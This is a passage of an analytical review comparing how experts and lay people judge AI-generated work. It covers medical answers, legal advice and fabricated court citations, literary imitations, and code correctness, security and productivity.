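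Two studies from 2026 made this comparison using identical answers from much better models, and their results differed. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated replies by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. The raters didn't know which model had written which reply. The physicians rated GPT-5 highest for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right degree of urgency, and thought its answers were the least likely to do harm. The lay raters gave all three models similarly high marks.

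The obvious mistakes of earlier models had almost disappeared. Physicians flagged invented facts in at most 0.7% of ratings for any of the three systems. The differences between the systems were therefore less obvious than an error like calling insulin a painkiller. The results call for some caution because Afolabi and colleagues capped Claude's answers at 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which may have lowered its scores for completeness. The lay group was also small and young, with an average age of about 25.

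Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, found that patients and rheumatologists largely agreed in their rankings of AI answers. Patient organisations for lupus and three related diseases supplied 80 questions, which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and the AI summaries in Google Search answered. Twenty patients and five rheumatologists ranked the answers from best to worst without knowing their source. The patients ranked Gemini first 59% of the time and the rheumatologists 63%. Google's summaries came last in 55% of the patients' rankings and 57% of the rheumatologists'.

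Some of that agreement was automatic, because Google gave no answer to 8 of the 80 questions and the researchers ranked it last for those. But these 8 questions account for only 10 percentage points of Google's last-place rankings, and they do not explain why both groups favoured Gemini.

At least two things might explain why these patients agreed with doctors when Afolabi's lay raters did not. Half had lived with their disease for more than four and a half years, so many probably had some expertise in it. The rheumatologists also rated every system highly for medical correctness, between 1.23 and 1.98 on a scale where 1 is excellent and 5 is inadequate. If all the answers are broadly correct, a doctor's ranking will depend more on qualities that a patient can also see.

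Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal, which the averages don't show. The reliability of a single rater's scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.11 for rheumatologists and between 0.07 and 0.20 for patients. A patient who disagreed with her own rheumatologist about an answer might well have agreed with another one.

### Accuracy and satisfaction

Most of these studies asked doctors about accuracy and patients about something else, so different scores may reflect different questions rather than different opinions. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has this problem. It used 59 real messages from patients' electronic health records. Six clinicians rated the quality and empathy of replies by clinicians and by AI systems, including GPT-4. Thirty lay people then rated their satisfaction with the clinicians'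 replies and with those of the AI system that had scored best, giving the AI an average of 3.96 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.05.

Kim and colleagues concluded that satisfaction did not necessarily match quality, because lay raters were most satisfied with the AI's cardiology replies, while clinicians rated its endocrinology replies highest. But the lay raters' satisfaction scores were 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19, so the apparent mismatch could easily be due to chance.

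The difference in satisfaction between the AI's replies and the clinicians' is much better established, and is probably partly due to the clinicians' brevity. Their replies averaged 254 characters, while the AI's averaged 1,471. People were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, but length had no reliable relationship to satisfaction with the AI's replies. A couple of sentences may be enough for a patient who knows her doctor and has just seen him, but the lay raters had not been part of the conversation.

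Patients can also strongly prefer one source's answers when both sources are about equally accurate. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (Vedder, Blank and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from GPT-4o and two specialists to 200 questions about weight-loss surgery. Another specialist, who did not know the source of each answer, judged that 6.5% of the AI's answers and 4.5% of the specialists' needed correcting. The study's 189 patients rated the AI 4.5 out of 5 for completeness and 4.1 for empathy, compared with 3.4 and 3.2 for the specialists. Overall, 65% preferred the AI's answers and 19% preferred the specialists'.

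The specialist who checked the answers liked the AI's too. He gave top marks for overall quality to 90% of its answers to easy questions, compared with 62% of the human answers. In *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten studies and found that raters gave AI answers higher marks for empathy in five of six direct comparisons with physicians. In one large study in the review, expert raters called 45.1% of a chatbot's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' replies. Shekar and colleagues criticise that study for not including the public among its raters.

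Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026), in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, showed 224 people a physiotherapist's answer and a ChatGPT-4 answer to one question from an online forum. About 37% of the participants had a degree in a health-related field, but having one did not predict whether a participant preferred the AI's answer for its empathy or clarity. The test could easily have missed an effect, because about 86% of participants preferred the AI on each measure, which left little variation to explain. Everyone also read the AI's answer second, and at about 290 words it was five times as long as the physiotherapist's.

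Patients trust physicians' replies more than AI's on some kinds of questions. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated replies to messages from people with cancer. For messages asking for general information, the panel trusted the chatbot about as much as the physicians. For messages about medical decisions, the panel gave the chatbot one of the two lowest trust ratings 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the physicians. The panel also rated 35% of the chatbot's replies about decisions as incomplete or only slightly complete, compared with 12% of the physicians'. They may not have needed any knowledge of oncology to notice that a reply left the question unsettled.

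Doctors and patients do seem to want somewhat different amounts of technical detail. Afolabi and colleagues found that, among GPT-5's answers, those physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote at up to about US grade level 17 (postgraduate), while physicians wrote at grade 11 or 12. Patients preferred answers that an AI had reworded for clarity and tone. Barone and colleagues also report that no model beat physicians on medical substance, but their expert assessment was simulated, so it is weak evidence of what real doctors would think.

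Rewording can make an accurate answer easier to read, but it doesn't help a patient recognise an inaccurate one. Obvious errors are now much rarer than they were with GPT-3. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 answered 150 questions about respiratory health, and only 4 of its answers contained a major factual error. A lay reader who objects to almost nothing would be roughly right about how often such a system makes major errors.

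The assessors still found 18 of the 150 answers clinically unacceptable, at least 14 of them for reasons other than a major factual error. Vedder and colleagues give an example of how an answer can fail in this way. Asked whether a gastric band is an alternative to a bypass or a sleeve operation, GPT-4o said it was, and mentioned weaker weight loss and possible complications. A patient could have found this answer clear, balanced and complete, but the specialist corrected it because surgeons now rarely use the band, so it is not an equivalent alternative.

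## Do lawyers and writers judge AI work differently from lay readers?

Experts in law or literature often have no single correct answer to check an AI's work against, because two lawyers can argue opposite sides of a question well and good critics can disagree about a story. They still judge the work's quality, sometimes in the AI's favor. In one blind test, US law professors preferred LLMs' answers to those of their colleagues. In another, trained writers rejected AI prose at first but preferred it once the model had trained on the books of the author it was imitating.

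### Which legal advice would a lay person act on?

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, put 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law to ChatGPT-4o and to three lawyers who specialised in those fields. UK residents then read nine answers by ChatGPT and nine by the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each. In the first experiment, the researchers told half of the 100 participants who had written each answer. A second experiment repeated the condition in which participants were not told.

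| | LLM's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeated (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

Participants were significantly more willing to act on the LLM's advice than on the lawyers' when they didn't know the source, though the gap was less than half a point both times. The difference was not significant when participants knew the source. Most of this change came from higher ratings for the lawyers, perhaps because people felt they ought to trust a lawyer over a machine.

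A third group of 110 people tried to tell the two sources apart and did slightly better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.59 (chance is 0.5).

The lawyers' answers were longer than the LLM's (170 words on average, against 124), so length can't explain the preference here, though it might in some of the medical studies. The LLM's prose was harder to read by a standard formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this.

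They also did not check whether the advice was accurate, so the participants may have been right to prefer the LLM's. One pair of answers shows how hard it would be for a lay reader to judge accuracy. A homeowner wants a metal fence, but the council has refused permission and told him to build a plain timber one. The LLM advised him to comply. The planning lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. Both answers cite legislation and sound sensible, but a homeowner who reads only the LLM's may give up a fence he was entitled to build.

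Some lay people look for a second opinion. *Credible, Not Always Correct* found that a minority of the Reddit users it studied compared answers from several LLMs, and that some posted an LLM's advice to a forum for comment before acting on it. The forum is probably the better check, since a reader there may know some law, while several LLMs may make the same mistake.

### Law professors judging their colleagues

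For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen contract law professors from fourteen US law schools, all of whom taught from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions like those first-year students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Ten were about a particular case or statute, ten about a legal doctrine, ten about applying the law to invented facts, and ten about policy.

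Each professor answered ten questions that someone else had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The researchers told both systems to write answers about as long as a professor's. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons, each between two anonymous answers, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. At least one answer in each comparison came from an LLM.

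In comparisons between an LLM and a professor, the LLM won 75.33% of the time on average (75.92% for Gemini and 74.75% for NotebookLM). All sixteen judges preferred the LLMs overall, each choosing them at least 56% of the time. As authors, individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the LLMs.

The judges could also flag an answer as harmful, meaning likely to mislead a student or hinder learning. They flagged 3.53% of the LLMs' answers and 12.06% of the professors'. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so the best professors were flagged no more often than the LLMs. These are not error rates, because the judges weren't grading correctness and an accurate answer can still confuse a beginner.

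Gemini won 74% of comparisons on the invented cases, where a good answer takes legal reasoning and not just memory, and 77% on questions about real cases and statutes. Salinas and colleagues also measured each professor's ability by their success as an author, and found that the abler professors were no less inclined to choose the LLMs' answers. Longer answers won more often, but length and other features of style explained only part of the LLMs' lead.

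The comparison favoured the LLMs in that the researchers asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to do no research, as they would in office hours. With more time and research, the professors' answers might have won more often. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and those from top-ranked schools were over-represented.

### Are experts always the harsher judges?

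The professors were harsh mostly towards one another, marking about one in eight of their colleagues' answers as harmful to students. The most experienced of the three doctors in Krichevsky and colleagues' study similarly objected more than the other two to both the physicians' answers and the chatbot's.

In general, experts penalise weak work more heavily than lay readers do, whoever wrote it. They will therefore look like an AI's harshest critics when its answers are worse than the human answers beside them, but may be among its strongest supporters when its answers are better. This pattern is clearest in blind tests, because experts sometimes mark AI work down when they know its source.

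The two legal studies can't show whether professors like LLMs more or less than lay people do, because no lay readers judged the answers about contracts and no lawyers rated the advice on fences. Preferring one answer to another is also weak evidence of how good either is. A professor could prefer an LLM's 90-word answer to a colleague's and still not trust the LLM to write a brief.

Research by the legal AI company Harvey gives reasons for such caution. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that even the strongest models in that research sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Hicks notes that these mistakes can look like ordinary legal writing, and that catching them takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

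### Lawyers who did not check

Hundreds of lawyers have made a much cruder mistake by citing court cases that AI made up. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two of them in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar at HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions that deal with such inventions. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

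Most entries involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries on 12 October 2026 and found that 885 of 1,492 (59%) involved people without a lawyer and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, attributed four US entries from the first seven months of 2026 to judges.

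Anyone can check whether a case exists on CourtListener, a free website. The lawyers in the database could easily have done this, but many apparently saw no need to. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that in many of them the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce false results. These lawyers had domain expertise but too little AI experience. About 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and limited support as likely pressures, though she doesn't compare these firms with similar ones that avoided trouble.

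Legal expertise and knowledge of AI protect a lawyer from AI errors only if he reads the decisions he cites. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief containing quotations that did not exist. When someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks and refiled the brief, which still misdescribed the cases. Brinsa reports that the court ordered him to pay $2,500.

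### Why the count is not an error rate

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, can't be used to calculate an error rate because it includes neither the total number of errors nor the number of attempts. Charlotin explains that it covers decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed and those a judge noticed but didn't write about. Its coverage is also better for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

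The number of documents US lawyers have filed that were written with AI is also unknown. If it were 100,000, 587 cases would be about 0.6% of them, and if it were a million, 0.06%. The true number may be very large. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection cases.

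For the same reason, the split between lawyers and others does not measure how much legal training helps. People without lawyers account for 59% of the US entries. That looks disproportionate, since they made 16.8% of federal civil filings in 2025 (excluding prisoners), according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. But the entries also come from state courts, and people without lawyers may use AI more.

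The trend is also hard to interpret. The database gained 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for much of the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. That view is reasonable, but the count could also fall if courts grew tired of writing about the problem.

In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson measured an actual error rate in a controlled test. They gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked the more than 8,000 citations that resulted. GPT-5.1, now an old model, made up 6.57% of its citations, a higher rate than some of its predecessors. That rate covers what the model wrote before anyone checked it, while the database records some of the fabrications that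 the person filing missed. Calculating how often lawyers catch fabrications would require knowing how many they received and how many they removed, and the ones they removed don't appear in court filings.

### Trained and untrained readers of fiction

Early studies of AI literature seemed to contradict each other. Porter and Machery (2024) found that non-expert readers often preferred AI-generated poems to poems by canonical poets, including Shakespeare. Studies with literary experts as judges found that human writers did better. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, attribute much of this disagreement to differences between the readers. But the studies also used different texts, and some compared AI with average writers while others compared it with professionals.

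Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, removed that difficulty by giving both kinds of reader the same passages. They asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, which included 20 extracts from the author's work. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time.

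The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and chose the passage that was better written or closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

| How often readers chose the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, before fine-tuning | about 27% | about 57% |
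| Better written, after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |
| Closer in style, before fine-tuning | about 29% | about 51% |
| Closer in style, after fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |

The "after" figures are Chakrabarty and colleagues' own estimates, and the "before" figures follow from their odds ratios. These ratios can mislead. The one for trained writers' judgements of style after fine-tuning is 8.16, which sounds as if they chose the AI passage eight times as often as the human one. But the ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI, the ratio is

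[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

A ratio of 8.16 therefore gives p = 74%, or about three AI choices for every human one.

Before fine-tuning, trained writers and general readers disagreed about which passages were better written. Afterwards, both preferred the AI's passages, general readers by a wider margin. On writing quality, preference for the AI's passages rose by about 31 percentage points among trained writers and 13 among general readers. Fine-tuning may not explain the whole increase, because the later test covered fewer authors and only one of the three models.

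The trained writers seem to have reacted to habits typical of AI prose. Before fine-tuning, they liked a passage less the more confidently detection software identified it as AI-written. General readers were much less sensitive to this. Clichés explained about 16% of the link between the software's confidence and the trained writers' dislike. The software recognised 97% of the AI passages before fine-tuning and 3% after.

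The two groups also gave different reasons for their judgments. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed explanations from the same 28 writers and an earlier group of 131 lay judges. Lay judges mostly mentioned clarity, organisation and flow, or said that a passage had moved them. The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and how imagery and syntax contributed to the meaning.

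Short imitations are a narrow test of literary talent. Novelists don't usually have to imitate another writer, and 450 words are too few to test whether a model can sustain a plot. The models are also old, so the poor results before fine-tuning may not hold for current ones.

### What is an expert when there is no right answer?

Goldman defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs, which fits a cardiologist better than a literary critic. A critic knows many true things about novels, but "this passage is better written" may not be true or false in the same way as "this patient has a heart murmur". If there is no correct verdict, there are no errors to detect, so we can't measure a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

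Trained writers agreed with each other more than general readers did about which passage was better written. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the writers scored 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after, while general readers scored 0.08 and 0.12. Law professors who saw the same pair of answers also agreed more often than a shared liking for LLMs would explain, and they agreed most on policy questions, which have no set answers. Salinas and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared professional standard.

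Agreement among experts is good evidence that a standard exists, but weaker evidence that the standard is right. Goldman's argument about counting experts applies here, because people who learned their taste in the same place do not judge independently. The writers came from a small set of programmes, and the professors all taught from one casebook, so shared training could explain their agreement.

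Marco and colleagues treat differences between readers' judgements as differences in what they value. They analysed judgements by 101 readers across five collections of AI and human stories, and estimated how much weight each reader gave to 17 measurable features of a text. The readers fell into two groups. One, made up mostly of non-experts, cared more about readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed and how emotion changed over the story. On this view, lay readers who prefer the AI's story want different things from a story than experts do, rather than failing to notice what experts see.

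Which readers to ask depends on the purpose. A publisher who wants to know whether a book will sell should probably ask general readers, and a writing programme choosing students should ask writers. This approach suits fiction better than law. The homeowner with the fence may value a clear and confident answer, but he also wants to keep his fence, and a court will not base its ruling on which writing he prefers.

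Experts can also change their standards when they learn who wrote something. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred AI passages. Some revised their beliefs about what AI could do, and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Others questioned the criteria they had used, or decided that writing's value lay in the process and intention behind it, which a blind comparison can't measure.

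## Does programming experience make people better judges of AI-written code?

Running AI-written code is a good way to find mistakes, which should make code easier to judge than a short story. But programmers also have to judge whether an attacker could exploit the code and whether using AI saves any time. Running the code often reveals nothing about security, because insecure code can do its ordinary job perfectly. Running it also can't show how long the programmer would have taken without AI.

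Programming experience seems to help people judge whether code is correct and secure, although the evidence is thin. It doesn't reliably help them judge how much time AI saves them. In the best-known experiment on this, experienced programmers believed AI had cut the time they took by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

### Is the code wrong?

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) studied how well programmers spot mistakes in ChatGPT's answers. They gave the free version, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers.

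The researchers then gave 12 people 20 minutes each to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The questions came from a set of eight, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly. Eleven of the participants were students, and all had programmed for three to eight years. They could run the code and read documentation, but they couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT themselves.

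The programmers spotted about 61% of the wrong answers, while the statistics learners in Li and colleagues' study had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. But the programmers had an easier task, because each time they also saw a human answer to the same question and could look for contradictions between the two.

The 12 participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong in 77% of cases. That is less bad than it sounds, because ChatGPT had answered most of the eight questions incorrectly. Seven participants said they missed errors because ChatGPT's explanations seemed logical and thorough.

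Some of ChatGPT's mistakes were hard to find by reading. Its code almost never contained syntax errors, which a computer would have rejected at once. More often, ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. In one of the 517 cases, someone asked why the file-upload area on a web page wasn't working. ChatGPT suggested checking the file's path and other things unrelated to the fault. The human answer was to add an identifier to the upload field. A reader would have to know how such pages work, or try ChatGPT's suggestions on the page, to see that they were useless.

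Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' familiarity with a topic and whether they overlooked wrong answers about it, although half of the participants blamed their own lack of expertise for the errors they had missed. The result is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference, because the study had only 12 participants, who rated their own familiarity and could skip questions on topics they didn't know. Skipping would have removed many of the least informed judgements.

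*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (Ma, Koedinger and Wu, 2026), a more recent study, found that technical experience does matter when people work with AI, at least if they have enough time. The study followed 36 students in a graduate course on data science for product managers. Some had computer science degrees and others came from business. All used Google's Gemini assistant to write Python code, and one assignment was to clean a dataset of 1,360 video games into which the researchers had inserted faulty entries.

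Technical experience made little difference to students' results in a class exercise that allowed about 15 minutes per task, but the more experienced students did better on homework, for which they had up to two weeks. Familiarity with LLMs did not predict success. The experienced students wrote clearer prompts and used the assistant to improve their plans, while novices used it more to get past immediate problems such as error messages.

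Good marks on an assignment are only indirect evidence that a student can spot mistakes, because a student can also score well by writing prompts that produce better code. Still, the result suggests that expertise is of limited use without time to apply it. Ma and colleagues found that a short demonstration improved students' prompts, but they concluded that learning to evaluate the output probably takes guided practice. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports that experts were more willing than others to finish less of a task in order to check an agent's work.

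### Is the code safe?

Security is harder to check than correctness because a flaw may show up only when somebody attacks the program. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) asked 47 people to complete five programming tasks. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students or professionals. The researchers randomly gave 33 people an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The other 14 had no assistant, but everyone could search the web.

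| Share of participants who wrote secure code | With assistant | Without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Restricting access to one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant wrote secure code less often on every task except the one in C, where Perry and colleagues saw no large difference. In the database task, for example, the assistant often built commands by pasting the user's text straight into them, which lets an attacker type a command where a name should go. Of the people with the assistant, 36% left their code open to this attack, called SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others.

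The code could work and still be insecure. One participant asked the assistant for code to sign a message, added a missing line after reading an error message, wrote some tests, and submitted the code when it passed them. The tests were a sensible way to check that the code worked, but they did not cover security, and the code was insecure.

On every task, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their code was secure than people without it. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, average confidence in its security was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it. The assistant therefore seems to have worsened both some people's code and their judgment of how secure it was.

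Experience probably offered some protection against writing insecure code. When Perry and colleagues pooled the five tasks, people with more years of programming tended to write more secure code. People who had never taken a security class had about half the odds of writing secure code, and having the assistant reduced the odds by about as much. All three results were borderline statistically significant, and none of the estimates for individual tasks remained significant after the study's correction for multiple tests. These results are also about the final code, which depends on how well people program as well as how well they judge the AI's suggestions.

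The rate at which people copied the assistant's code comes somewhat closer to measuring judgement. On the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of its outputs, compared with 25% for those without. On the encryption task, the figures were 9% and 22%. The two groups differed little or not at all on the other three tasks. Security experience may have helped people recognise particular dangers, such as SQL injection, without making them more careful in general.

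Participants who wrote secure code also trusted the assistant less, but some of these comparisons rest on very few people. Among participants with the assistant, only about one wrote secure code for signing a message, and about four for the folder task. Even with more people, the pattern would be hard to interpret, because someone who can see a flaw will both fix it and think less of the tool.

The size of the security problem may also depend on the task. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people who wrote C with AI suggestions produced only 10% more security bugs than a control group. That fits the weak result for C in Perry and colleagues' study. Codex is long out of date, so neither experiment is a good guide to how often current models write insecure code.

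### Does the tool save time?

Programmers have much less evidence when they judge whether AI makes them faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers' beliefs about this with measurements. The researchers work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests what AI systems can do.

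They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Most of the developers had programmed for over a decade, and on average they had worked on their project for five years and contributed 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then assigned each task at random to allow AI or forbid it. There were 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they reported how long they had spent, including any changes that reviewers asked for. The measure of AI's effect was

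(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result, and gave them details of the projects and the study's design. The table shows what each answer implies for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI. A value of −50% would mean that tasks took half as long when AI was allowed.

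| | Effect of allowing AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Estimate by the developers afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The measurement was imprecise, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, but even the low end is far from what anyone expected. After completing all their tasks, the developers had reduced their estimate of the time saved by only four percentage points.

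The developers could also choose not to use AI on tasks where it was allowed. If they had known when it would slow them down and cared only about speed, they could have avoided most of the slowdown. But some may have used it for other reasons, such as finding the work more pleasant.

Developers find it hard to judge from experience how much time AI saves because they never do the same task both with and without it. The 16 developers averaged about 15 tasks each, roughly half of them with AI, and the tasks varied in difficulty. A developer can see that her code works but not how long she would have taken without the tool, so time saved resembles a credence good, whose value is hard to judge even after use.

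Programming expertise may still help people predict AI's effect. The developers' forecast was about 14 percentage points closer to the actual result than the outside experts' forecasts, perhaps because the developers knew their own projects. The trial included no novice programmers, so it can't show whether novices would have guessed better or worse. It does show that people can know a codebase very well and still be wrong about whether a tool is helping them work on it.

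Becker and colleagues used 143 hours of screen recordings and other data to examine 21 possible causes of the slowdown, and found evidence for five. Many of the causes were specific to this setting, and the researchers warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not speed up the same developers. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, though 93% had used LLMs, so a lack of practice with the tool may have contributed to the slowdown, but it would not explain why they failed to notice it.

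### What about newer tools?

By early 2026, a similar trial had become much harder to run. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second study, begun the previous August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. When they could use AI, the original developers now took 18% less time (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so either group could have seen no benefit.

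METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these figures. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The drop in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have contributed.

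A trial could understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose all of a developer's tasks take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 10% for half of them and by 60% for the other half. Her average saving is 35%. If she submits only the tasks on which AI helps little, because she is unwilling to do the others without it, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

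This argument depends on the assumption that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most. The earlier trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, but a developer can greatly overestimate the total benefit and still be right that AI helps more with one task than with another. The assumption is therefore reasonable, though it makes the size of the correction very uncertain. METR calls the new data only very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown.

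Time had also become harder to measure because some developers now worked on something else while an agent did a task. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, as well as fixed tasks that developers can't select.

Other evidence points to large gains from current tools. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined the public code of OpenAI's current coding agent, also called Codex. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced developer would have needed to produce each contributor's daily output without AI. The estimates exceeded 24 hours for a small but growing share of these daily outputs. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents have more than doubled Anthropic researchers' total output, if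 the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

A programmer who still believes that AI slows experts down, because a careful trial found this in 2025, is therefore probably wrong about today's tools. But programmers' own estimates aren't necessarily accurate either. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the original trial, which measured a slowdown, was under way. The survey and the trial involved different people, and value is not the same as speed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a reason to treat the survey's larger figures cautiously.

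METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group in the survey. METR suspects this was because they had in mind its earlier findings that other programmers had badly misjudged the tool. If so, knowing about those findings affected their beliefs in a way that using the tool had not.

A developer may also be right that AI makes her faster but overlook the extra work it creates for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data the company Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers' gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change all grew several times faster. The developer who saved time writing the code may not notice the added review time because a colleague may be the one reviewing it.

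### Do experienced programmers trust AI less?

In the 2025 edition of Stack Overflow's annual developer survey, the largest regular source on what programmers think of AI, 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI's output, down from 43% the year before, and 46% distrusted it. Use had still grown, and 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to. The most experienced developers were the most suspicious, with 20% highly distrusting AI and only 3% highly trusting it, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

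These figures are more compatible with the optimism of the developers in the METR trial than they may seem, because the survey was about whether AI's output was accurate, while the trial was about whether AI saved time. A developer can think that a tool makes many mistakes and still expect to finish sooner by correcting its draft than by starting from nothing.

Stack Overflow (2026) reports that more than 87% of survey respondents had some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31% in 2025. But the question had changed, and the new answer options let people say what they trusted AI for.

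| Trust in AI's output at work (14,304 respondents, 2026) | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

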